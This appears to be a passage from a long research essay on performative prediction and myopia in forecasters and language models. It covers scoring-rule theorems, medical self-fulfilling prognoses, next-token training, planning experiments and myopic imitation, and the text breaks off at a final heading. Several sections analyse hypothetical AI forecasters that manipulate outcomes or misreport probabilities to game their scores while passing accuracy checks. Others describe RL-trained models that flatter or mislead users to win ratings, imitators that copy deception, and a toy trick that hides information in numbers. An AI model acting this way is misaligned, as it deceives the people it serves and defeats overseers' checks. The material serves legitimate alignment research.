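Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the trouble can arise even when there is only one honest forecast. Their result covers proper scoring rules that are strict, meaning that no other report ties with the honest one. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a possible world in which that forecast is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better.

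The proof starts from a world in which every announced probability comes exactly true, so a forecaster scores best by announcing an extreme one. It then shifts the true probability slightly towards a chosen fixed point. The extreme forecast is no longer honest, but it still scores better than the fixed point. For example, if announcing p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, the only fixed point is 60%, and announcing it gives an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the true probability 96% and gives an expected score of 0.92.

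In that world, each extra point in the announcement adds 0.9 points to the true probability. To see what happens under weaker influence, set the slope of the expected quadratic score to zero. With two outcomes, this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the amount by which the true probability moves for each point of the announcement. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the forecast is exactly 50%.

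This is the intuition behind a more general theorem in the paper. If nature draws f at random from a sufficiently smooth family of functions, then with probability 1 no optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, so no such forecast is honest.

Even a small influence on the outcome makes a predictor exaggerate. Suppose a forecast of 90% would be accurate, and each point above that raises the true probability by only a tenth of a point. The forecast with the best expected quadratic score is then 95%, which makes the true probability 90.5%.

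The theorem does not cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both honest and optimal. If a forecast of 100% made the run certain, the forecaster would earn the maximum score of 1 without misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that people might want more than honesty from such a forecaster, and that ideally it would not consider how to influence the world at all. That influence matters more than the 5 points of exaggeration, because a depositor who loses money in the run gains little from the forecast's accuracy.

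### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a bound on how far the best forecast can be from the truth. Let L be the forecast's greatest influence at any point. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is at most L times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it is never more than L/2. If L is 0.1, the forecast can be off by at most 5 percentage points. For the logarithmic score, the paper's bound works out to about 0.22 × L, or about 2 points when L is 0.1.

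The smaller limit for the logarithmic score is less reassuring for rare events. A forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is off by less than a percentage point, but it understates the risk tenfold. The researchers found that errors under the logarithmic score remain large when measured on a scale of odds if the fixed point is close to 0 or 1.

They then calculated the best forecasts in simple simulations where f is a straight line. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for influences up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the errors shrank, because a strongly influential forecast comes nearly true whatever it is.

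The researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them within their time limit. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five true ones. The average error was 0.10, and the middle half of the worlds had errors between about 0.04 and 0.14. An error of 0.10 could mean that one probability is 7 percentage points too high and another is 7 too low.

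Errors above 5–10% were common in the simulations, but the simulated worlds were drawn at random, and nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble them. The error correlated with the forecast's influence (0.31), but more strongly with how far the fixed point lay from an even spread of probabilities (0.41). A forecaster has more to gain by exaggerating when the outcome is already fairly predictable.

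### Whether a better scoring rule would help

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a better rule exists in principle. If the designer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence, some proper scoring rule keeps the error of the forecast with the best expected score as small as the designer likes. If the influence is also below 1, there is only one fixed point, and a rule can bring that forecast as close to it as the designer likes.

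The rule makes the penalty for a given error grow with the probability p, in proportion to e^(kp). The slope condition then gives an error of f′(p)/k, so a larger k produces more honest forecasts.

But the penalty for a misreport varies enormously with the true probability. If the influence is at most 0.5 and the designer tolerates an error of one point, k must be 50. The score then penalizes the same misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. The researchers imagine paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at the other. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect.

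The rule also leaves the forecaster with a preference about what happens. Where there are several fixed points, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest. In the bank example, a score that rises with the probability of a run would favour the forecast near 90%. The forecaster would be almost perfectly honest, and the bank would probably still fail. A designer could reverse the rule to favour the forecast near 10%, but would then be using the forecaster to calm depositors. That may be a good policy for banks, but the designer has to know in advance which outcome is better, and the forecaster still gains from its effect on the world.

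With three or more outcomes, even the guarantee of honesty fails, because for any given limit on influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down a line, so the rule can heavily penalize every move away from the truth. With three, there are curves of forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were honest. The proof constructs a world in which moving the forecast along such a curve makes the outcome more predictable, and this raises the score by more than the penalty for misreporting.

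The unavoidable error may be small. When influence is small, the proof gives a lower bound on the error of only about 0.013 times the influence, although the true minimum could be higher. The theorem shows that no rule can make the best forecast arbitrarily accurate, but not how accurate a practical rule could make it. The larger problem is that a perfectly accurate forecaster could still prefer one outcome over another.

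### Fining a forecaster for misreporting

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a different remedy, which is to let the client audit the forecaster and fine it for misreporting. The further the forecast is from the probability the event would have had without the forecaster's influence, the more likely an audit is to catch the forecaster.

Chan studies two ways a forecast might affect an event. Under drift, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early, which raises prices. Under reversion, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win.

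No finite fine makes honesty optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule, except when the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. For very small exaggerations, the gain is proportional to the exaggeration's size and the expected fine is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the fine when the exaggeration is small enough.

The earlier example of a 90% forecast with an influence of 0.1 is a case of drift, so Chan's formula for the quadratic score applies. Suppose the expected fine is (m/2)(p̂ − p)², where p̂ is the forecast, p is the original probability and m reflects the size of the fine and the chance of detection. Without audits, the forecaster announces 95%. Larger fines bring the announcement closer to the honest forecast of 90% but never all the way to it. The forecaster announces 92.5% if m is 1.6 and about 90.5% if m is 16.

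Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The client pays the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and relies on the audit alone. The forecaster can no longer gain by making the outcome predictable, so its best policy is to announce p, which minimises the expected fine.

For this to work, the chance of a fine must depend on p, and Chan acknowledges that this assumes some knowledge of the number the client wants. After a single bank run, an auditor knows that the run happened but not whether its probability was 60% or 90%. Chan also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A designer could perhaps subtract a penalty during training, but would need an estimate of p to calculate it.

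Under reversion, the fixed payment with audits has another drawback. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. In Chan's model, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. The payment scheme would still reward that forecast, because Chan defines honesty by the original probability. The forecaster then has no reason to manipulate voters, but readers get a forecast that became wrong when it was published. Oesterheld and colleagues would call that forecast dishonest, because they require accuracy after the announcement.

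### Prognoses that lead doctors to withdraw treatment

Medicine provides the best-documented cases of forecasts that may bring about what they predict. When doctors expect that a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will not recover, they often withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 patients at one American centre, of whom 1,431 had died with uncertain potential to recover. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because pessimism might have limited their treatment too.

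Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that, with continued support, the patient would wake and leave hospital alive. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and all the experts did so in 227. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases.

These are opinions about what would have happened, and nobody can check them. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a system where withdrawal is common. Some families may also reasonably choose withdrawal when recovery is possible but unlikely. The study therefore does not measure how many of the deaths were preventable, but it does show why a hospital's own records cannot settle whether its pessimism was justified.

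Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors continued treatment. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. None of them had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 68 were severely disabled or dead.

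Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome. The 39 patients excluded because of early withdrawal also resembled those who did badly rather than those who recovered. Goetze and colleagues conclude that self-fulfilling prophecy is unlikely to be the main explanation, though they cannot rule it out. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful prognosis using several signs identifies many patients who would not have recovered anyway.

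A forecast can be self-fulfilling even for those patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw support from someone who would have died a week later, the prophecy is operative. In either case, doctors see only the death, so they learn nothing about whether their forecast was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a machine that learns from the results of its own recommendations could make this problem worse, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

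An election forecast could also change the result it predicts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, an online collection of cases, quotes a mathematical argument that a pollster who knows how voters respond to polls can always find a forecast that comes true without changing the winner. There may also be a forecast that comes true but changes the winner. The collection gives no example of an election where this was shown to have happened.

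Its Ebola example describes the opposite effect, in which a forecast may have helped prevent what it predicted. In the summer of 2014, forecasters projected 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The number proved far too high, but commentators later credited it with helping to trigger the international response. A forecaster that wanted a good accuracy score would have had a reason not to issue such a useful warning.

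### Accidental harm and strategic choice

These medical studies give no evidence that the doctors chose their forecasts to make them come true. Forecasts can cause this kind of harm without any strategy behind them, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although they would benefit from it most.

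Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, the figure is 40% with radiotherapy and 25% without. A model trained on records of patients who all received radiotherapy predicts 70% and 40%. If the hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, those with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival falls to 25%. The gap between the groups widens, so the model becomes better at ranking patients by their chance of survival. A hospital that monitored only this ranking would think the model was working well.

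The model's forecast of 40% is now wrong by 15 points, and a calibration check would reveal the error. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good calibration doesn't indicate success either. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has changed no decision that affects survival. Their proofs cover simple cases with two groups of patients and a single earlier policy for everybody, so real hospitals may be messier. The researchers recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, ideally by giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others.

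A strategic forecaster would behave differently from this model. Suppose the hospital sets its threshold at 30%. The model trained on old records still predicts 40% for fast-growing tumours, so those patients receive treatment and the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 25% would also be accurate, because the hospital would then withhold treatment. Under the quadratic rule, 40% scores 0.52 and 25% scores 0.625. A forecaster that used the threshold to maximise its score on this one question would therefore announce 25%, and it would still pass checks of its accuracy. The special scoring rules for two outcomes offer no guarantee here, because the outcome jumps at the threshold and the forecast's influence has no upper limit.

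The strategic forecaster needs to know how people respond to its forecasts, which the model trained on old records can't learn because those records contain no examples of such responses. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f, but f can include the forecaster's uncertainty about how people will react, because it can average over the possibilities. A capable system might form beliefs about these reactions from general knowledge about doctors or depositors, without ever testing its influence.

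Poor knowledge of f would make some manipulation too risky. If depositors ignored the newspaper and the chance of a run stayed at 10%, a forecast of 100% would score −0.8 instead of 0.892. An honest forecast of 10% scores 0.82 either way. If those are the only two possibilities, announcing a certain run beats the honest forecast only when the forecaster is more than about 96% sure that depositors will react as f describes. The hospital forecaster needs less confidence. If it announces 25% and the doctors treat the patient anyway, its expected score is 0.475, only slightly below the 0.52 for an honest forecast of 40%. Announcing 25% therefore has a higher expected score than the honest forecast if the forecaster is more than 30% sure that the doctors will withhold treatment.

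## Language models trained to predict the next token

A forecaster can act strategically only if somebody reacts to its forecasts. Nobody reacts to a language model's predictions during pretraining, the first stage of its training, because the text it has to predict already exists.

### Training on fixed text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the training text includes "The nurse locked the door". The model receives "The" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "nurse" 2%, its log loss on that token is about 3.9. It then receives "The nurse", even if it gave another token a higher probability, and predicts again. If it gives "locked" 5%, the loss is about 3.0. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the total loss over the passage.

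In training, the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it rather than from its own earlier guesses, a method called teacher forcing. A guess therefore cannot make later tokens easier to predict, and there is no effect on the world for a stop-gradient to remove.

*Steering Behaviour* (2022), an Alignment Forum post by Murphy and Megan, includes a thought experiment about a model that tries to steer towards text that is easy to predict. The word "this" occurs 10,000 times in its training data. An ordinary word follows it 9,999 times, and a rare symbol follows it once, before a long string of a's. The model would predict the symbol after "this" because the a's that come next are very easy to predict.

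Suppose the model gives the symbol a probability of 50% and halves the probability of everything else. Its loss on the next token rises by about 0.69 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the remaining case the loss falls by about 8.5, which is less than 0.001 when averaged over all 10,000 cases. The string of a's doesn't become more common, because the prediction doesn't change how the text continues. Training therefore pushes the model back towards the true frequencies.

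When someone uses the model to generate text, it samples a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and takes the longer text as its next input. Its outputs therefore affect its later inputs. Plain pretraining doesn't include this process, so it doesn't reward the model for influencing those inputs. A trained model might still steer its text towards passages that are easy to predict, if it generalised in a way that training did not select for.

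### Three meanings of non-myopia

People have used "non-myopia" for three ways a language model can look beyond the next token. It can compute ahead, by working out what is likely to come later in the text or storing information that will help predict it. It can sacrifice accuracy on the current token to do better on later ones. Or it can choose an output in one conversation because of the score it will receive in another.

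Computing ahead often helps a model predict the current token. In the comments under Murphy and Megan's post, the writer gwern gave an example using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He described an orange predator from India and asked for the animal's name in a sentence where the next word had to be "a" or "an". GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "a", which fits "tiger". When he forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger". For an orange ape from Indonesia, it split the probability about 55 to 45 between the two articles, perhaps because people write both "a orangutan" and "an orangutan".

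A reply defending the post argued that this foresight is still myopic in the sense that matters for safety. GPT-3 infers the noun because doing so helps it predict the article, and it doesn't sacrifice accuracy on the article to predict the noun better. Absolute myopia therefore allows extensive reasoning about the future, just as predicting a strong chess player's next move may require working out the opponent's replies.

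A model is per-token myopic if it chooses each token only to improve the score on that token, so it never gives up accuracy on one token to score better on later ones. A per-episode myopic model can make that trade within an episode, but gives no weight to its score in other episodes. If training treats each conversation as a separate episode, such a model won't choose tokens in one conversation to improve its score in another.

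Hubinger has argued that per-step myopia, which for a language model is per-token myopia, should be easier to verify than per-episode myopia. An overseer would only need to detect whether the model is optimising over several steps at all. To verify per-episode myopia, the overseer would have to find out whether the optimisation stops at the end of the episode.

### How later tokens affect earlier computation

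Although a model's predictions cannot affect its later inputs in pretraining, its internal computation can affect its later predictions. A transformer, the usual design for language models, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at every position in the text. A mechanism called attention feeds the hidden states of earlier positions into the computation at later ones. The loss on the tenth token therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the third.

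Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out the calculation. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j. The model uses the same weights everywhere, so the gradient is a sum over positions:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

For three tokens, the sum has six terms. Three describe how the computation at each position affects the loss at that same position. The other three describe how the computation at position 1 affects the losses at positions 2 and 3, and how the computation at position 2 affects the loss at position 3. Through the last three, training encourages the model to prepare for later tokens.

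*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, gives an example from earlier work on how models recall facts. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it retrieves information such as the tower's location, even though the next token is almost certainly "is". That information is useful only if a later token depends on it.

A commenter on the essay described a toy model that separates this preparation from steering. The model reads a number x and predicts the x-th Fibonacci number, then the next one. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. One component reads x and produces notes. A second uses the notes to make the first prediction, and a third uses the notes and the correct first answer to make the second prediction.

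If x is 10, the correct answers are 55 and 89. The second component could help the third by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. The third could then add 34 to 55. Training discourages this trick, because the decimals make the first answer slightly wrong, and the third component receives the true 55 whatever the second one answers. But training rewards the component that makes the notes for both predictions, so if it has little room, it may leave out something useful for the first prediction to make space for something useful for the second.

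Pretraining is therefore myopic about a model's outputs but not about its internal computation. The trade-off in the notes comes from limited capacity, as other commenters on the essay pointed out. A model with unlimited capacity could prepare for every later token without losing accuracy on the current one.

### How much models prepare

Wu and his co-authors tested whether models prepare for later tokens because training rewards that preparation, which they called pre-caching. The alternative, which they called breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps most with the current token also happens to help later. To distinguish the two, they trained myopic models, with the gradient terms from later losses removed. These models can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts a hidden state to improve the prediction of a later token.

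They first built a task in which it helps to prepare for later answers. The model reads a series of random numbers. With probability p, the correct answer at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current number. Calculating the sine for the current number doesn't help with the current answer, but a small model does much better if it stores one sine at each position than if it has to calculate ten at once.

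The ordinary models learned to store the sines. With p at 0.3, their normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Even with p at 0.01, when any particular sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one.

The difference was much smaller on real text. The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at its smallest size, 124 million weights. The table shows the average loss per token.

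| Model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No credit from later tokens | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the next token, using an ordinary model's stored hidden states | 3.26 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

Removing the credit from later tokens raised the loss by 0.12, so the model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one near the start of a text, where it could use all its computation on the next token, but soon fell behind because it lacked information prepared at earlier tokens.

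The third row of the table comes closest to measuring sacrifice. That model benefits from another model's preparation and does none of its own, yet it improves on the ordinary model by only 0.02. On this estimate, the ordinary model puts about 2% less probability on the current token than it could have, and the difference is small enough that some of it may be chance variation between training runs. The GPT-2 evidence therefore favours breadcrumbs.

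Myopic training hurt performance more in larger models when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Janus reports the same trend from informal experiments at the company Conjecture on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, but gives no figures. All of these models are small by current standards. The trend suggests that larger models rely more on preparing for later tokens, but it does not show that they sacrifice more accuracy on the current token to do so. Wu and colleagues estimated that sacrifice only for GPT-2.

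### Planning a rhyme

Computing ahead should help a model write a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to lead up to the rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

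Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it could follow with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features that stood for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When they suppressed these features, Claude ended the second line with other rhymes such as "habit" much more often and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make Claude end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

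Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. They therefore developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

Researchers collected 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they subtracted the model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" from its average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

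Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma2 9B normally completed one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final word of each couplet and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must have made that rhyme more likely.

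A second test used 500 questions whose answers were nouns. Steering the model at the question mark towards a different noun also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. This controlled intervention supports gwern's argument.

These experiments are strong evidence that language models compute ahead, even in a model with a billion weights. They do not show that a model sacrifices accuracy on one word to make the next easier to predict. Human poets also choose the middle of a line to suit its rhyme, so a model has to anticipate the rhyme to predict their next word as accurately as possible.

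### How far ahead models compute

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tried to measure how far ahead language models plan. It compressed the computation a model does before an output into a short code, then measured how much information the code contained about later tokens. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information declined steadily with distance, and the plan mainly covered the next few tokens. On a different task, which rewards working backwards from the end, the code contained a good deal of information about distant tokens. The result held for models trained to predict one token at a time and for models trained to predict several.

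Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained probes, small predictors that read a model's hidden states, to recover information about later reasoning and the final answer. If the model had a precise plan at the start, the probes should have found the answer early, but they usually found it reliably only near the end of the reasoning, even for simpler tasks.

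The probes sometimes picked up an early hint of the answer, especially on questions that depended more on meaning than on a chain of steps. But answers based on this hint were less accurate than the model's answers without written reasoning, and much less accurate than its answers with written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the early signal reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

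*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* calls this a "myopic horizon", but both studies measure how much a model computes ahead, not what it would give up for a later gain. A model that cannot hold a long plan in its hidden states may still write one down and follow it. Training can also reward a model for a distant result that it didn't foresee. A short internal horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave myopically.

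### The steering tests of 2022

Murphy and Megan tried to test behaviour directly by asking models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one abusive and false and the other a friendly greeting. The letters themselves are harmless, so Murphy and Megan reasoned that if a model avoided the abusive answer's letter, it might be anticipating text that its training had taught it to avoid.

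They measured the log-odds between the two letters as the next token. A value of zero means the letters are equally likely, and a value of 1 means one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. They used 1,088 test prompts and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were friendly or both were abusive. They compared four sizes of GPT-3 with four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

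The GPT-3 models had values near zero, while three of the four InstructGPT models, all but Curie, clearly steered away from the abusive option. On the control prompts, all the InstructGPT models were close to neutral. The researchers built the prompts by combining about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates, so they warned that the results were less certain than the number of prompts implied.

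They later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way. It might have learned to give a low probability to a letter that appears next to abuse in the prompt, without anticipating anything. They therefore designed a second test with two kinds of prompt.

With an indifferent-to-repetition prompt, the letter alone is a reasonable answer, as in the first test. A repetition-implied prompt leads the model to repeat the whole option, for example by telling it to say one sentence if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Murphy and Megan proposed that a model which steers harder on repetition-implied prompts is non-myopic, because choosing the wrong side of the coin would commit it to writing the abusive sentence. Equal steering on both kinds of prompt would suggest myopia. They had not finished this comparison when they published the post, so their completed results cover only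 the first test.

Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained most of these models on examples written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. These texts presumably contain little abuse, so a model that only predicts their next token would avoid a letter that usually leads to abuse, and would avoid it more the likelier the abuse was. It would pass the test for non-myopia without sacrificing any accuracy on the next token.

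One commenter made a similar objection using a prompt that describes an AI as never offensive. A good next-token predictor would then favour the harmless letter, so the commenter didn't see why the same behaviour should count as myopic in one case and non-myopic in another. The reply was that the training matters. Steering is more likely to be a sign of non-myopia if the model has learned from scores on whole completions and the prompt contains no request for politeness.

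### Why looking ahead need not involve a sacrifice

Another commenter objected to the definition behind the tests, which counts a model as non-myopic if it compromises on the next token to lower its loss over several. With a proper loss, the commenter argued, the best prediction of the next token and the best prediction of the next several tokens come from the same probability distribution. For two tokens,

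P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁).

Suppose a text continues with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Two tokens are equally likely to follow A, while the same token always follows B. A model that reports these probabilities has an expected log loss of about 0.67 on the first token and 0.42 on the second, or 1.09 in total. If it instead favours B, the continuation that is easier to predict from, by reporting 40% for A and 60% for B, its loss on the first token rises to 0.75. Its loss on the second stays at 0.42 because the text still continues with A 60% of the time. A model that minimises its loss over both tokens therefore makes the same first prediction as one that minimises its loss on the first alone.

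A difference appears only when the model generates text. It writes A if it picks the most likely next token, but B if it searches for the most likely pair, because the pair starting with B has a 40% chance and each pair starting with A has only 30%. A programmer can add such a search without retraining the model. For this reason, a third commenter doubted that myopia within a sentence has much to do with safety.

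The first part of this objection seems right for an ideal predictor. A real one has limited capacity, so it may still divert some computation from the current token to prepare for later ones, as the GPT-2 experiment suggests. But this only makes the model slightly less accurate and doesn't change the text.

The commenter preferred to reserve "non-myopic" for models that act to benefit future episodes. The authors' side replied that this was one legitimate meaning among others, and cited Hubinger's argument that per-step myopia should be easier to verify. His argument is a good practical reason to study behaviour token by token, but it doesn't answer the mathematical point.

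### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning on whole responses removes both of the conditions that make pretraining myopic about outputs. The model writes its own text, so each token becomes part of the input for the next. It then receives a reward, R, for the complete response. Under REINFORCE, the method from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the update is proportional to

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

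where π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. The same reward multiplies every term, so the first token gets credit for everything that follows from it.

Murphy and Megan describe how this could go wrong. Suppose a correct answer to a technical question earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a vague answer earns nothing. A model that would be right 70% of the time can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points from a definite answer, so it does better to open with "It depends". A model in pretraining would begin with those words only as often as its training text does. Reinforcement learning raises their probability as long as they lead to higher rewards.

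The argument about proper losses doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the reward isn't a score for reporting true probabilities. The model may now accept an unlikely first token because of the text it leads to. It may not need new foresight to do this. As a commenter on the steering tests suggested, a pretrained model already contains predictions about how a response will continue, and reinforcement learning may mostly find and use these.

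The length of the episode then determines which sacrifices training will reward. If training rewards each response separately and gives it no credit for later ones, a model gains nothing from making the user easier to please in the next exchange. If a single rating covers the whole conversation, an early message that flatters or misleads the user can earn credit for the good rating at the end, so the hospital forecaster's strategy for Monday can work within a single episode.

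The model would still get no reward for acting across conversations. Aidan O'Gara, who commented on a draft of Murphy and Megan's post, proposed that two outputs belong to the same episode if the model used one to produce the other. He wrote that it would be much more surprising to find a model increasing the rewards for text it had not written, for example by influencing the person who rates later outputs. Training could still select for such behavior through an outer loop, as population-based training did in the small experiments.

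### How far the models of 2026 are still predictors

Pure predictors still exist. Maar and colleagues tested both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of their open models, except for Qwen3 32B, which had no public pretrained version. But the assistants that most people use began as predictors and were then trained further on demonstrations, human ratings or the results of tasks, so it is no longer safe to assume that they choose each token only for its accuracy.

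*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers largely blame teacher forcing for next-token models' weaknesses in planning and long reasoning. One remedy is to change pretraining so that the model predicts several future tokens at once, and the paper proposes having it predict a summary of the text to come. Both methods reward a model more for computing ahead, but neither rewards it for changing what comes next, as long as the text to be predicted is fixed.

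*How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that a growing share of training data comes from language models or shows their influence. The assumption that the text is independent of the predictor therefore no longer quite holds.

The assumption that predictions don't affect what they predict fails completely when a model predicts text it is writing. If it gives a token a 70% chance and samples from its probabilities, the token appears 70% of the time. Every forecast is therefore a fixed point, meaning it matches the probabilities it produces, as in the world from which Oesterheld and colleagues start their proof. The model then scores best by making a single continuation certain. Pretraining does not reward this, but a model that went on minimising its loss while it wrote would have a reason to make its text predictable.

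To do so deliberately, the model would have to recognise that the text was its own. Janus reports that larger pretrained models often become aware that they are generating text, because their output drifts away from the human training data. One reader doubted this, because pretraining should penalise a model for claiming to be a language model unless the training text contains such claims, and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Others replied that they had seen the same behaviour, but offered no controlled experiment.

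## A myopic system that imitates a strategic one

Language models learn to predict what people write, and people plan ahead. A predictor can therefore act strategically by accurately predicting what someone with a strategy would write, even if it has no strategy of its own.

Suppose a bank trains a model to imitate one of its financial advisers. At each point in a conversation, the model predicts the adviser's next message, and training scores only that prediction. The adviser plans months ahead. In January she recommends a free savings account that earns her nothing, because clients who trust her are more likely to buy a pension in June, and the pension pays her a large commission.

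The model has learned from the adviser's past conversations that she recommends the free account 90% of the time. Reporting 90% gives it the best expected score, so when the bank lets it write to clients, it usually recommends the free account. In June it reads the conversation so far and predicts her sales pitch just as accurately. The model gave no weight in January to its score in June, and the commission was never part of its score, but it still carries out the adviser's whole plan with the clients because it predicts each step accurately.

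### What myopia adds to imitation

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger treat a myopic imitator as a possible design for safe advanced AI. It would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. For example, it wouldn't give someone a simple plan in order to make that person easier to imitate later. The bank's adviser would be easier to predict if her client never bought a pension, since she would then send the same reminder every month. A model that cared about its total score for the year might therefore discourage the client from buying one, but a myopic model would not.

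The imitator's myopia protects the client only from schemes that the imitator itself would have added. Hubinger, posting as evhub, defended a design of this kind in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). In a comment discussion about what the model should imitate, dxu reconstructed the views of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described a dilemma. A good enough imitation will include any deception that the original would practise. An imitation too crude to include the deception will probably also lack the planning that made the original worth copying, because deception and planning both come from choosing actions for their consequences.

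Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception. He proposed imitating something that isn't deceptive but is too slow or compute-intensive to run directly. His usual example was HCH, a hypothetical setup where a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Yudkowsky replied that faithful copies of a trusted person would arrive far too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to a model that merely behaves like the trusted person, but he wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate.

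It seems right that myopia cannot make a bad adviser safe to copy. But the copy adds no schemes of its own, so the bank can concentrate on choosing a good adviser and copying her accurately. Accuracy matters a great deal, because an imitator that is myopic and trying to do the right thing can still misunderstand the person it observes. Xu and Hubinger imagine one that sees a person buying paperclips, concludes that people want as many paperclips as possible, and turns the universe into paperclips.

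### Instances that cooperate without communicating

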